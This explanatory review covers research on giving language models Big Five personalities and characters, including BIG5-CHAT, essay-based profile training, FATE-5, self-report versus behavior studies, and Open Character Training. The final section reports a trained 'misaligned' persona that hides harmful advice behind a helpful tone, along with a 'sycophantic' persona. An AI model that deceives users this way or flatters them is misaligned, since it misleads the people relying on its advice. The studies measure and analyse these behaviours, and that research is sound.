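Li and colleagues started with 846,304 Facebook posts, each with Big Five scores. For each trait, they sorted the posts by score and labeled the top third "high" and the bottom third "low". They then fine-tuned five copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, one per trait, to complete posts. Each prompt gave a trait, a level and the first five words of a post, and the target response was the rest of the post. One high-openness post began "who's got time to eat?" and continued "I'll just have a can of frosting." Li and colleagues call these models expert generators.

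To get conversations instead of posts, they took 10,000 scenarios from SODA, a collection of everyday dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote. One speaker's line came from SODA. A larger model, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, wrote the other speaker's reply, and an expert generator influenced its choice of words through a 2021 method called DExperts. At each step, both models give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the method combines the two:

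$$z_t^{\text{combined}} = z_t^{\text{base}} + \gamma\, z_t^{\text{expert}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the set of scores, or logits, at position $t$, and $\gamma$ sets the expert's influence. For this dataset, $\gamma$ was 0.5. Logits are logarithms of probabilities, apart from a constant, so adding $\gamma$ times the expert's logits to the base model's amounts to multiplying the base model's probabilities by the expert's raised to the power $\gamma$. Suppose the base model makes "rest" 1.5 times as probable as "celebrate", while the high-extraversion expert makes "celebrate" 4 times as probable as "rest". With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the expert's factor of 4 becomes its square root, 2. This is larger than 1.5, so "celebrate" has the higher combined score, and the procedure always picks the token with the highest score.

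The formula adds the expert's whole score, so general habits of Facebook writing can enter the replies along with the trait.

Each scenario has ten replies, a high and a low one for each of the five traits, for a total of 100,000 single-turn dialogues, or 20,000 per trait. Models wrote both sides of every conversation, and people's writing influenced the dataset only through the expert generators, though Li and colleagues call it human-grounded. A later paper, *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025), describes the dataset as synthetic dialogue data.

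### Where the trait scores came from

How well the data reflect real personalities depends on the scores attached to the posts. Li and colleagues describe these as the writers' own trait scores, but *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which they cite for the data, describes tweets and blog posts whose scores a separate model had estimated from the text of each message. The Facebook posts may be a different collection with real questionnaire scores. This is doubtful, though, because a classifier that Li and colleagues built on RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, could tell high scores from low ones 93.8% of the time on posts it had not seen.

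Personality is normally much harder to infer from Facebook posts. Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer traits from users' status updates. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' self-reports, about as good as models trained for the purpose. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.29 distinguishes the top third from the bottom third only about 63% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on 2,468 student essays whose writers had completed a personality questionnaire. It was right 50% to 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and adding the Facebook posts did not help.

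Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the essays, which are long and introspective. A more likely explanation for the gap is that a model computed the Facebook labels from the words in each post, which would make them easy for another model to reproduce. The data would still reflect real people indirectly, because models that estimate personality learn from people who have taken questionnaires. But the data would also favor stereotypes, since a post that mentioned a party would count as extraverted no matter who wrote it.

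Vu and colleagues trained small adapters that feed numerical trait scores into almost every layer of a model. Two psychologists who read the output could tell low, neutral and high levels of the Big Five traits apart with 87.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The traits were easy to recognize partly because the text was so typical. Text written for high extraversion mentioned drinking and parties, while text for low extraversion mentioned books and computer games.

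### How well the data express the traits

Li and colleagues tested the expert generators with their classifier, which detected the intended trait level in 80.4% of the posts that an expert completed from the first five words. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to do the same task, reached 59.2%. This task is harder for a prompted model because the first five words may already suggest the opposite trait. When GPT-4o-mini could write a new post on the same topic, it reached 78.5%, close to the experts' result. The comparison also favors the experts because the classifier was trained on the same posts as they were.

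Human ratings give the dataset better support because they did not depend on the Facebook labels. Two graduate students compared 200 of its dialogue replies with replies that LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct wrote from a prompt naming the trait and level. They judged the BIG5-CHAT reply to express the trait better in 50.3% of cases and worse in 10.0%, with ties in the rest. They judged it more realistic in 47.8% of cases and less realistic in 10.0%. The students were not psychologists, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

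### One pair of replies as SFT data and DPO data

In one scenario, Sharif has helped Karis out of a difficult situation and asks how Karis feels. The high-extraversion reply calls Sharif a lifesaver and suggests celebrating with a drink. The low-extraversion reply thanks him, admits to feeling drained, and proposes going back to a room to rest.

For SFT, these replies become two separate training examples. In the first, the prompt contains the label "extraversion – high" and Sharif's words, and the target response is the suggestion to celebrate. In the second, the label is "low" and the target response is the reply about resting.

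DPO uses both replies at once. When the label is "high", the celebratory reply is the chosen response and the quiet one is the rejected response. When the label is "low", the roles are reversed. As in the barbecue example, the replies also differ in ways unrelated to sociability. The celebratory reply has three exclamation marks, while the quiet one has none. High-extraversion replies are also slightly longer on average, at 57 tokens compared with 51 for low-extraversion replies.

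Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for one pass through the data, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 for DPO. On the 70B model, each training run took about 24 hours on four GPUs.

### Questionnaire scores barely separate training from prompting

BIG5-CHAT tested the 8B and 70B versions of LLaMA-3-Instruct on the BFI and a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. Each cell of the table gives two average scores across the five traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first is from when the model was supposed to score high on the traits, and the second is from when it was supposed to score low.

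| Method | BFI, 8B | BFI, 70B | IPIP-NEO, 8B | IPIP-NEO, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the trait | 4.7 / 2.0 | 5.0 / 1.6 | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.9 / 1.4 |
| SFT, trait also in prompt | 4.8 / 2.0 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| DPO, trait also in prompt | 4.6 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.4 | 4.7 / 2.3 | 4.9 / 1.2 |
| Ten dialogues in prompt | – | 4.1 / 2.2 | – | 3.7 / 2.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training induces traits more strongly than prompting, but the difference is small. On the 70B model, prompting already reaches or nearly reaches the top of the scale, so training can improve only the low end, where it lowers the average by 0.2 or 0.3 points. On the IPIP-NEO, the 8B model's high and low scores differ by 2.4 points under all three methods. The DPO version failed on neuroticism in that test, scoring 3.8 when it should have been high and 3.7 when it should have been low. With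 only a prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 5.0 (high) and 1.3 (low) on the BFI, the same as the 70B model after SFT.

The comparison also has an important confound, because the trained models received a prompt naming the trait and its level, as they had during training. The experiment therefore compares training plus a prompt with a prompt alone. The prompt-only baseline used a single sentence, such as "You are a person with high extraversion," with no questionnaire items, so the comparison doesn't test the circular prompts that motivated the project.

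Li and colleagues did not report a control in which the trained model had no personality prompt, but there is a hint in a side experiment. They used prompts with ten BIG5-CHAT dialogues that showed the trait without naming it. These produced fairly mild BFI scores on both the untrained 70B model (4.1 and 2.2) and the SFT model (4.2 and 2.1). Naming the trait in the prompt may therefore be much of the reason that scores were extreme after training.

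Questionnaires may also be a poor way to measure the benefit of data about writing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that a chatbot's answers about itself may not match the personality people perceive when they talk to it. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) scored traits from dialogues and found that prompts clearly affected openness and neuroticism but had a weaker effect on conscientiousness and agreeableness. By contrast, BFI scores for the prompted 70B model were close to 5 on all five traits.

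Li and colleagues did run one test on free text. Their models replied in SODA scenarios that were not in the training data, and they used the classifier to check whether each reply showed the intended trait. DPO did significantly better than the other methods, and SFT did about as well as prompting. This is probably the paper's best evidence that training adds something beyond prompting. The result also fits DPO's training on the difference between the two replies in a pair. But the classifier was again the one trained on Facebook posts, so a DPO model could also score well by exaggerating the stereotypes in the classifier's labels.

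### Do the traits go together as they do in people?

In human data, the five traits are correlated. All except neuroticism tend to rise together, and people high in neuroticism tend to be lower in the others. Li and colleagues computed these correlations from about 619,000 people's IPIP-NEO answers and compared them with the correlations in the models' scores. They measured the difference between the two tables of correlations with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries and is zero for a perfect match.

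The distance was 2.10 for prompting, 2.06 for DPO and 1.55 for SFT, so only SFT was clearly closer than prompting to the human correlations. Even SFT was not very close. A table of five traits has 20 entries off the diagonal, so a distance of 1.55 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35 in each correlation, against 0.47 for prompting. The comparison is also a little odd, because the human correlations describe differences among people, while the models' correlations come from raising or lowering one trait at a time. The models' correlations show, for example, how much a model's answers about agreeableness change when it is made more extraverted.

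### Reasoning scores rose after SFT and fell after DPO

Li and colleagues also tested the models on social reasoning, mathematics, common sense, general knowledge and avoiding common falsehoods. Without a personality prompt or personality training, the 70B model averaged 54.5 across the five areas and scored 59.8 in mathematics. The next table gives the averages for models with high and low traits, and the mathematics scores for neuroticism, which had the most extreme results.

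| Method | High traits, average | Low traits, average | High neuroticism, mathematics | Low neuroticism, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 49.7 | 50.1 | 29.1 | 61.8 |
| SFT | 60.1 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 65.3 |
| DPO | 48.3 | 53.4 | 22.1 | 62.5 |

Nearly all of SFT's apparent gain in reasoning comes from one test, CommonsenseQA, which has five answer options per question. The original 70B model scored only 27.0 on it, not far above the 20 expected from guessing, while the smaller 8B model scored 51.8. The 70B model surely had the knowledge and was failing for some other reason, such as the format. After SFT, the high-trait models averaged 77.4 on this test. CommonsenseQA accounts for about 5.0 of their 5.6-point gain in the overall average, and for more than the low-trait models' entire gain. On the other tests, SFT mostly preserved the original ability, which is still a good result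 because the personality prompt alone lowered it.

DPO's losses also varied by test. The high-agreeableness DPO model scored 34.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 74.5 for the original model. But it scored 87.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with the original's 80.6, so it is unlikely to have lost its general ability to reason. GSM8K lets a model write out a solution, whereas software for multiple-choice tests usually compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. DPO may have disturbed those probabilities without doing much damage to the model's knowledge.

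The sharp drop in math scores with high neuroticism has a different cause. The DPO model scored 15.2 on GSM8K, but the original model scored only 26.0 when prompted to be neurotic, so most of the drop came from the role itself. The model may have written about its worries instead of finishing the problem, though the scores alone cannot confirm this. The SFT model still scored 76.0 in the same role.

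### Why SFT and DPO might differ

Li and colleagues suggest that DPO's objective fits poorly with what reasoning tests require, and the loss gives some reason to expect this. SFT trains the model to reproduce coherent replies. Most of their wording came from LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, the model being trained, so SFT needed to change the model little. DPO rewards only a larger difference between the chosen and rejected replies, which the model can achieve in ways that also alter its answers to unrelated questions.

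SFT may also have made the model express its assigned personality less strongly outside conversation. Its training examples show personality through tone in everyday talk, so the model may have learned to express neuroticism in a chat without it affecting arithmetic. If so, this milder expression would also explain why SFT did no better than prompting in the unseen scenarios, while DPO expressed the traits more strongly but had larger side effects.

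Both explanations are guesses, because Li and colleagues did not vary $\beta$, run DPO after SFT, or mix ordinary questions into the training data. Any general rule is also doubtful, because SFT on BIG5-CHAT preserved reasoning in the next larger model in the family but not in the 8B model. SFT reduced the 8B model's GSM8K score from 64.7 to 14.5 with high traits and 12.1 with low ones, while DPO gave 70.6 and 38.9. Overall, across tests that also included programming, the 8B model lost ability with every method.

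### The parallel with human psychology

In the 70B model, high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion and low neuroticism were generally associated with better reasoning scores. Li and colleagues note that psychologists have found similar relations in people, and take this as a sign that training instilled something deeper than a style. Openness, which is also associated with better reasoning in people, made no clear difference except in mathematics after SFT.

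The parallel with human findings is weak and depends partly on the method. After DPO, the low-agreeableness model scored slightly higher than the high-agreeableness one (51.3 against 49.7). The 8B model scored better on average with high neuroticism than with low under prompting, SFT and DPO. Its GSM8K scores after DPO were 71.9 for high neuroticism and 3.0 for low, an equally extreme reversal of the 70B pattern. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts the human findings. The results for extraversion and conscientiousness were more consistent across the two model sizes.

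Even a consistent match would not show that the traits work in models as they do in people. Psychologists compare different people, whose abilities may differ for many reasons, whereas Li and colleagues compared versions of one model playing different characters. A model playing a careless person may give careless answers because the character would. One playing an anxious person may do badly at mathematics because the texts it learned from contain many anxious people who panic over it. Such imitation would produce the human pattern without anything like anxiety taking up the model's attention. Prompting alone produced some of the same differences, so those differences are not evidence that training had a deeper effect.

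### Limits of the dataset

BIG5-CHAT changes one trait at a time, but a real person has a level on all five. Later work has tried to induce whole profiles. The Facebook users had a median age of 22, so the replies may express extraversion or agreeableness the way young people do online. Every dialogue has a single reply, which leaves open whether a trained trait would last through a long conversation. Chen and colleagues had tested training against a contrary prompt, but Li and colleagues did not, so their results provide little evidence about robustness to opposing instructions.

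Li and colleagues also found that characters with high neuroticism or low agreeableness tended to distort situations by inventing disasters or bad motives. In one scenario, a neurotic character treats a dropped package as a catastrophe. In another, a disagreeable character responds to an offer of snacks by asking what the other person wants. Such replies may portray the character well, but a model trained on them could distort situations in the same way when a user needs an accurate account. Li and colleagues also warn that a model skilled at imitating how particular people or groups write could help someone impersonate them or commit fraud.

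## Can training on personal essays reproduce a whole personality profile?

Li and colleagues changed one trait at a time in BIG5-CHAT, whereas Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, tried to give models whole personality profiles by training them on students' essays. After training, the models' questionnaire answers varied less but hardly ever matched the intended profile.

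### The essays and the training

The data were 2,467 essays of about 770 words each. According to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), most of the writers were first-year psychology students, who wrote down whatever came to mind and then completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. The dataset reduces each trait score to "positive" or "negative", so the five traits allow 2⁵ = 32 profiles.

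Rajput and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5. For SFT, the prompt named a profile and the target response was an essay by a student with that profile. OpenAI's moderation system rejected about 300 essays, so the researchers left them out for every model. After setting aside a test set, they had 1,652 essays for training, about 52 per profile.

They also trained the four open models with DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). ORPO (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) adds a term to the SFT loss that shrinks as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one. It doesn't need a frozen reference model or a separate SFT stage.

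Hong and colleagues designed ORPO after noticing a weakness of SFT. When they trained a small model only on the chosen responses in a set of dialogues, the rejected responses became more probable too, presumably because both were the same kind of text. The same could easily happen with essays, because a model trained on an introvert's essay gets better at writing student essays in general, including those of extraverts.

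DPO and ORPO both need a rejected essay for each chosen one. Rajput and colleagues picked three at random from students whose profiles differed in at least one trait. They didn't use only exact opposites because the model would then never learn to distinguish two people who differ in a single trait. But random selection makes the pairs very noisy. If all profiles are equally common, 15 of the 31 other profiles have the same label as the chosen essay on any given trait, so nearly half the pairs contain no information about that trait. The two essays in a pair are also about different things, whereas the two replies in a BIG5-CHAT pair answer the same remark.

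In a second version of the training, the prompt also contained answers that fitted the profile for about half the questionnaire items. The researchers kept the other half for the test. The target response was still the essay, so the model was trained to write essays from questionnaire answers, which is the reverse of what the test required.

### Steadier answers are not always better answers

Rajput and colleagues gave the models the IPIP-NEO questionnaire in three formats, with numbers, phrases or letters as the answer options. SFT reduced the spread of the answers by roughly 15% to 33%. For GPT-3.5 with numbered options, for example, it fell from 1.80 to 1.23. The researchers describe the effect as general, but their table covers only four of the five models and leaves out DPO and ORPO.

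These figures appear as variances in the table but as standard deviations in the text. If they are variances, the untrained models' answers varied almost as much as random ones, since picking uniformly at random from the whole numbers 1 to 5 gives a variance of 2.

Lower variance is not necessarily an improvement, since a model that answered 3 to every item would have no variance but would also show no personality. The paper also doesn't make clear what kind of variation it measured, describing the variance only as calculated over the 32 profiles. If it measures how much a model's answers vary while it plays one person, a lower figure is better. If it includes differences between the 32 people, a lower figure could mean that the model plays them all in much the same way.

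Rajput and colleagues conclude that prompt format hardly matters after training. However, answers can have the same spread in all three formats and still differ from one format to the next. A direct test of robustness to rewording would check whether the model, given the same profile and item, gives the same answer in each format.

### At most three matches in 32

To test whole profiles, Rajput and colleagues told the model which of the 32 profiles to play, had it write an essay in character, and then gave it the questionnaire items one by one. A trait counted as positive if its average score was above 3 on the five-point scale. A profile counted as a match only if all five traits were correct.

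The next table gives the number of matches out of 32. In cells with two numbers, the first is for training on essays alone and the second is for training with questionnaire answers in the prompt.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
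| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 1 / 2 | – | – |

A model that guesses every trait at random would match one profile on average. A model that always gives the same profile, whatever the prompt, would also match one, because that profile is correct once. The highest score was 3 matches, by Gemma-7B before fine-tuning. Its score fell to 2 after SFT and to 1 after either DPO or ORPO.

Even a score of 3 is weak evidence of skill. The probability of getting at least three matches by guessing is

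$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{32}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{32}\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{32-k} \approx 0.08$$

The table contains 31 results, so guessing alone would produce two or three scores that high. The 26 trained versions made 31 matches in total, compared with about 26 expected from guessing. Rajput and colleagues also tested versions of three models without the usual safety restrictions, in case refusals were the problem. None of these scored above 3 either.

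### Good scores on single traits can hide poor profiles

Rajput and colleagues say that their models' scores on single traits were close to those in earlier studies, but argue that such scores overstate success. Simple arithmetic supports this. A model that is right 70% of the time on each of five independent traits gets all five right only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). At 60% per trait, it gets all five right 8% of the time. To match the whole profile 90% of the time, it would need to be right about 98% of the time on each trait.

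The same arithmetic gives some reason to doubt the single-trait scores. The trained models matched 31 profiles in 832 attempts, or 3.7%. If the errors are independent, that corresponds to only about 52% accuracy per trait. They might not be independent, since a model that always got one trait wrong could average 80% and never match a profile. Rajput and colleagues give no table of single-trait scores that would settle this.

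Rajput and colleagues use two of the essays to show how one error makes a whole profile wrong. In one, a student who lives at home describes a great night out, wants more fun, and resents having to explain every outing to the family. After SFT, GPT-3.5 labeled the writer open, agreeable, neurotic, low in conscientiousness, and extraverted. The first four labels were correct, but the student had scored as introverted on the questionnaire, so the profile as a whole was wrong. The researchers think the model gave too much weight to the partying and too little to the student's restricted social life.

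That may be right, but the student could also have scored just below the cut-off for extraversion. The example also involves a different task, because the model judged a real writer's personality instead of playing a character.

### Is an exact match too strict?

Real people would often fail this test too. Suppose trait scores are normally distributed, the cut-off is at the median, and people's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.9. A person who retakes the questionnaire then gets the same label on a given trait about 86% of the time and, if the traits are independent, the same five labels only about 46% of the time. Splitting each Big Five trait into high and low creates much the same problem as the Myers–Briggs types have. Requiring an exact match also gives no credit for getting four of the five traits right.

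The requirement for each trait is lenient. A model playing an extravert, for example, only needs an average slightly above 3. The models still met all five requirements about as often as guessing would, so strictness does not explain their poor results.

The more serious problem is that the test prompt names the traits. It tells the model to answer as if it were "positive in openness", with a similar instruction for each of the other four traits, so even the untrained models were given the target profile. Naming a single trait in the prompt had shifted scores strongly in the BIG5-CHAT experiments, but here naming all five had little effect. Five instructions at once may have been too many for the models to follow, and "positive in neuroticism" is an odd phrase. The numbered scale also ran from 1 for "very much like me" to 5 for "not like me at all", so a model that used the more usual order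 would have given the opposite profile.

Rajput and colleagues conclude that the essays lack the cues needed to express a personality faithfully. Their test cannot show this, because models also failed it when they had no training on essays and were given the answer in the prompt.

Other work suggests that the cues are weak. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, report that classifiers predating large language models were generally right 55% to 65% of the time on each trait in these essays. They prompted GPT-4 and four smaller models to do the same task, and none was consistently reliable. *BIG5-TPoT* (2025), which uses 5,810 later essays of the same kind, judges them insufficient as a benchmark. Three quarters of them have fewer than 55 sentences, and many of those sentences may be unrelated to the 60 questionnaire items.

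The training may also have been too light. By default, the released code uses a warm-up that gradually increases the size of each update over the first 500 steps. SFT takes only about 620 steps to make three passes through 1,652 essays in batches of eight. The paper's main text describes a much shorter warm-up, so it is unclear which applied. Rajput and colleagues trained each version only once, and discarded 6% to 10% of the questionnaire answers because they were in the wrong format. They did not ask people to judge the models' essays, which might have shown traits that the questionnaire missed. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are poor evidence about what current models can learn.

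### Training on questionnaire answers works better

*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) came much closer to reproducing whole profiles, though it used a graded measure instead of exact matches. Each trait has a target between 0 and 100, and the root-mean-square error gives the typical distance between the target and the questionnaire score. A model that always scores 50 has an error of 28.9.

In Cho and colleagues' method, a small network turns the five target scores into 64 vectors and places them in front of the text the model reads. The model's weights stay fixed at this stage. The network trains on about 30,000 BIG5-CHAT replies, 16,000 Reddit comments by people with known Big Five scores, and questionnaire items with answers calculated from the profile. For example, a target of 75 on extraversion becomes a 4 on a five-point item about being talkative. Finally, they use DPO with a LoRA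 adapter to make the model's conversation more natural.

They tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-13B on two questionnaires left out of training. The errors were 8.9 to 12.4, compared with 18.0 to 25.4 for a prompt that stated the target scores. Two other methods, including PsychAdapter, were trained on the same dialogues and comments but not on the questionnaire answers. Their errors were 27.3 to 39.8, and most were about as large as the error from always scoring 50. This fits Rajput's finding that a model can learn from people's writing without learning to report their profiles.

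Training on questionnaires would be expected to improve results on questionnaires, and one of the two tests, the BFI-2, extends the BFI, which was in the training data. But the training also seems to have made the models' traits easier to recognize in conversation. In another test, two copies of a model with different profiles talked for ten turns, and language models judged which one showed more of a given trait. The judges were right 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the copies had not been trained on questionnaires, and 75.3% of the time when they had.

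Human raters judged the trait correctly 78.7% of the time with FATE-5 and 73.3% with the prompt, but found the prompted conversations more natural. They judged only one trait per conversation, so the evidence that FATE-5 reproduces whole profiles still comes from questionnaires.

### Do models act the way they describe themselves?

A model could match a profile perfectly on a questionnaire and still not behave as the profile predicts. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues tested this in *The Personality Illusion* with 18 models, from small base models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

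They first compared six base models with their instruction-trained versions. In self-reports, the instruction-trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their Big Five answers varied 40% less. Training also made answers more consistent in Rajput's experiment.

The researchers then gave 12 instruction-trained models tasks from psychology. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model was told that some of the 32 cards would lose it points, and it chose how many to turn over. Other tasks measured stereotyping, sycophancy, and honesty, including whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Each model did every task 27 times, with different system prompts and amounts of randomness in its output.

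Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-235B did best, with 82% of its links in the human direction, and was the only model reliably above chance. GPT-4o reached 68%.

A weakness of these correlations is that they compare 27 runs of one model that differ only in its settings, whereas psychologists compare people with quite different personalities. If the model's self-reported extraversion barely changes between runs, that score cannot predict much.

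Han and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem because its persona prompts changed the self-reports a great deal. A persona with strong self-control raised self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. The agreeable persona's link with sycophancy ranged from none to weak but significant, depending on the style of the prompt.

In the 2026 follow-up by Kocielnik and colleagues, models differed greatly on questions about specific intentions. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliable positive correlation overall. The correlation for Qwen 235B, which had done well in the earlier study, dropped from 0.72 to −0.14.

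The self-reports were fairly stable between the two setups, but some of the behavior was not. A model's sycophancy after answering the questions was almost uncorrelated with its sycophancy in a fresh conversation, so answering the questions seems to have influenced its behavior. Stereotyping was very stable, but the models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to stereotype more. Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 personas, which generally made self-reports steadier across conversations but did not restore the link between self-reports and behavior in any model.

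*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar gap in models' advice. The models endorsed thinking before acting but often recommended impulsive actions.

Asking a model to adopt a personality can still affect how it writes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* notes that the persona prompts of Serapio-García and colleagues changed generated text in the expected ways. Models' self-reports seem to differ most from their decisions.

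Training can change a model's decisions, as it did in Liu and colleagues' "thinking" and "feeling" models. Questionnaires cannot show whether it also changed the decisions of Rajput's models. This is one reason to measure traits by what a model chooses, as *Open Character Training* does.

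## Open Character Training: do trained traits survive requests to drop them?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their assistants to have a particular character, but they have not published the full details of their methods. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of such training, with its code, data and models. The developer chooses one character for all users, so the training does not personalize a model to an individual. It is relevant here because it combines DPO and SFT, and because Maiya and colleagues tested in some detail how firmly the two methods fix a trait.

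Open Character Training trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on each of 11 personas. Eight mostly describe manner or temperament: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values. "Loving" is gentle and supportive, "flourishing" tells hard truths for the good of humanity, and "misaligned" hides harmful advice behind a helpful tone.

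### From a written character to trained weights

Each persona begins as a "constitution", a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter."

In the next step, DPO, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. It answers a set of user prompts in character, with the constitution in its system prompt, and its answers become the chosen responses. The student, the model in training, answers the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers become the rejected responses. The training data leave out the system prompt, so the student learns to answer as if the constitution were always there. Some prompts are general questions, while others target a particular statement in the constitution.

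Maiya and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters with DPO ($\beta = 0.1$) and added two terms to the loss. One penalizes movement away from the reference model at each token. The other is 0.1 times the SFT loss on the chosen response, which helps prevent the drop in that response's probability that plain DPO allows.

A weakness of the pairs is that different models wrote the two responses, so they differ in persona and also in every other way that GLM's writing differs from the student's. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to the Big Five and had the teacher write both responses. This changed the intended trait with less effect on the others. Adapters still shifted the traits strongly at rank 1, so capturing a single broad trait seems to take very little capacity.

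### Training a model on its own self-descriptions

After DPO, the student generates its own data for SFT. It writes 10,000 answers to ten reflective prompts, one of which asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography of the student. It also generates 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both speakers in character. Half have no set topic, and the other half prompt it to reflect on itself. Training ends with one pass of SFT through all 12,000 transcripts.

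This stage is meant to add details that the constitution leaves out. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI." The self-descriptions may also help make the persona the model's default, because they state what the assistant is like, while the DPO data only show it responding in character. The conversations are included partly for variety. Maiya and colleagues found that the conversations had much more diverse prose than the reflections, and say this improved the text the models wrote after training.

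The researchers call this stage "introspection", which is a little misleading. The model has the full constitution in its system prompt while it writes, and they remove it only before training. SFT therefore partly repeats what the DPO stage taught, in another form. It also adds about 8 million tokens of training data to the 6 million used for DPO. The researchers did not compare this stage with an equal amount of extra in-character dialogue, so any benefit might come from more training rather than from self-description. *A list of research directions in character training* includes the relative importance of the reflections and the conversations among its open questions.

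### Which trait does the model pick?

Because self-reports are unreliable, Maiya and colleagues measured what they call revealed preferences. A system prompt names two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", drawn at random from a list of about 150. It tells the model to adopt one of them without saying which. The model then answers a prompt from a collection of real chats, and GLM 4.5 Air judges which trait the answer shows. After 25,000 answers, the researchers rate the traits with the Elo system from chess, in which the expected chance that trait $A$ beats trait $B$ is

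$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A trait rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their pairings.

Before training, Qwen more often came across as methodical and formal, Llama as colloquial, and Gemma as excitable or even anxious. Training on the loving constitution spread the trait ratings further apart and made the three models' rankings much more alike. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings (1 means identical order) rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Training also suppressed opposing traits, although the constitutions concentrate on desired behavior. For example, both the loving and the flourishing models chose arrogance less often. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the constitution's broader intent as well as its explicit wording.

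The rise to 0.87 applies to one persona, and some convergence was likely because all three models were trained on the same teacher's answers. That teacher was also the judge, and it may recognize a trait most easily when a model expresses it as the teacher would. *EigenBench* (2025), in which several language models judge one another's answers against a constitution, separately supports the success of the Llama model trained on the loving persona.

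Revealed preference measures behavior more directly than a questionnaire does, because the judge looks at an actual answer. But the model is choosing only a manner of speaking, so the measure does not show whether a loving model would make different decisions, as the "thinking" and "feeling" models did when they picked between two machines.

### Eight requests to drop the role

In their main test of robustness to opposing instructions, Maiya and colleagues added each of eight endings to 500 prompts. One ending was "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." Another was an instruction to try very hard to respond neutrally. In the earlier tests on Myers–Briggs types, the contrary prompt was an instruction to adopt the opposite personality, whereas these endings are only instructions for the model to drop its current one.

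"Open Character Training" compared four ways of creating a persona: a system prompt containing the constitution, activation steering, DPO alone, and DPO followed by SFT. A classifier fine-tuned from a small language model predicted which of the 11 personas each answer came from. Its F1 score combines the proportion of a persona's answers it identifies with the proportion of its predictions of that persona that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would give about 0.09.

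The models dropped prompted personas most easily, often going back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered personas held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Trained personas held up best on average across the three models, and using both training stages worked better than DPO alone.

The wording of the requests, however, favors trained models over prompted ones. At least four of the eight ask the model to answer naturally, as it normally would, or in the way that feels most like itself. A prompted model has to drop its persona to comply, because it normally answers as an ordinary assistant, but a trained model may now answer in character by default and can comply without changing. The test is a reasonable way to check whether training changed the default, which is what Maiya and colleagues wanted to know, but it is weaker evidence that a trained trait withstands an instruction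 that conflicts with it. Three of the requests do conflict, since they ask for neutrality or for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but the published scores are averages over all eight.

The classifier also had to assign every answer to one of the 11 personas, even if the answer showed none, so a slightly poetic answer could count as much as one written entirely in verse. A high F1 means the persona is still recognizable, but the trait may be much weaker than before.

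*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) used a stronger contrary prompt, an entire constitution. It paired each of the released loving, sarcastic and misaligned Qwen models with system prompts for all three personas and scored the nine combinations on each constitution. Training accounted for 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 21.5%. Training's share was 95.2% for how loving the answers were, but only 42.6% for how misaligned they were. A loving prompt undid most of the misaligned and sarcastic behavior.

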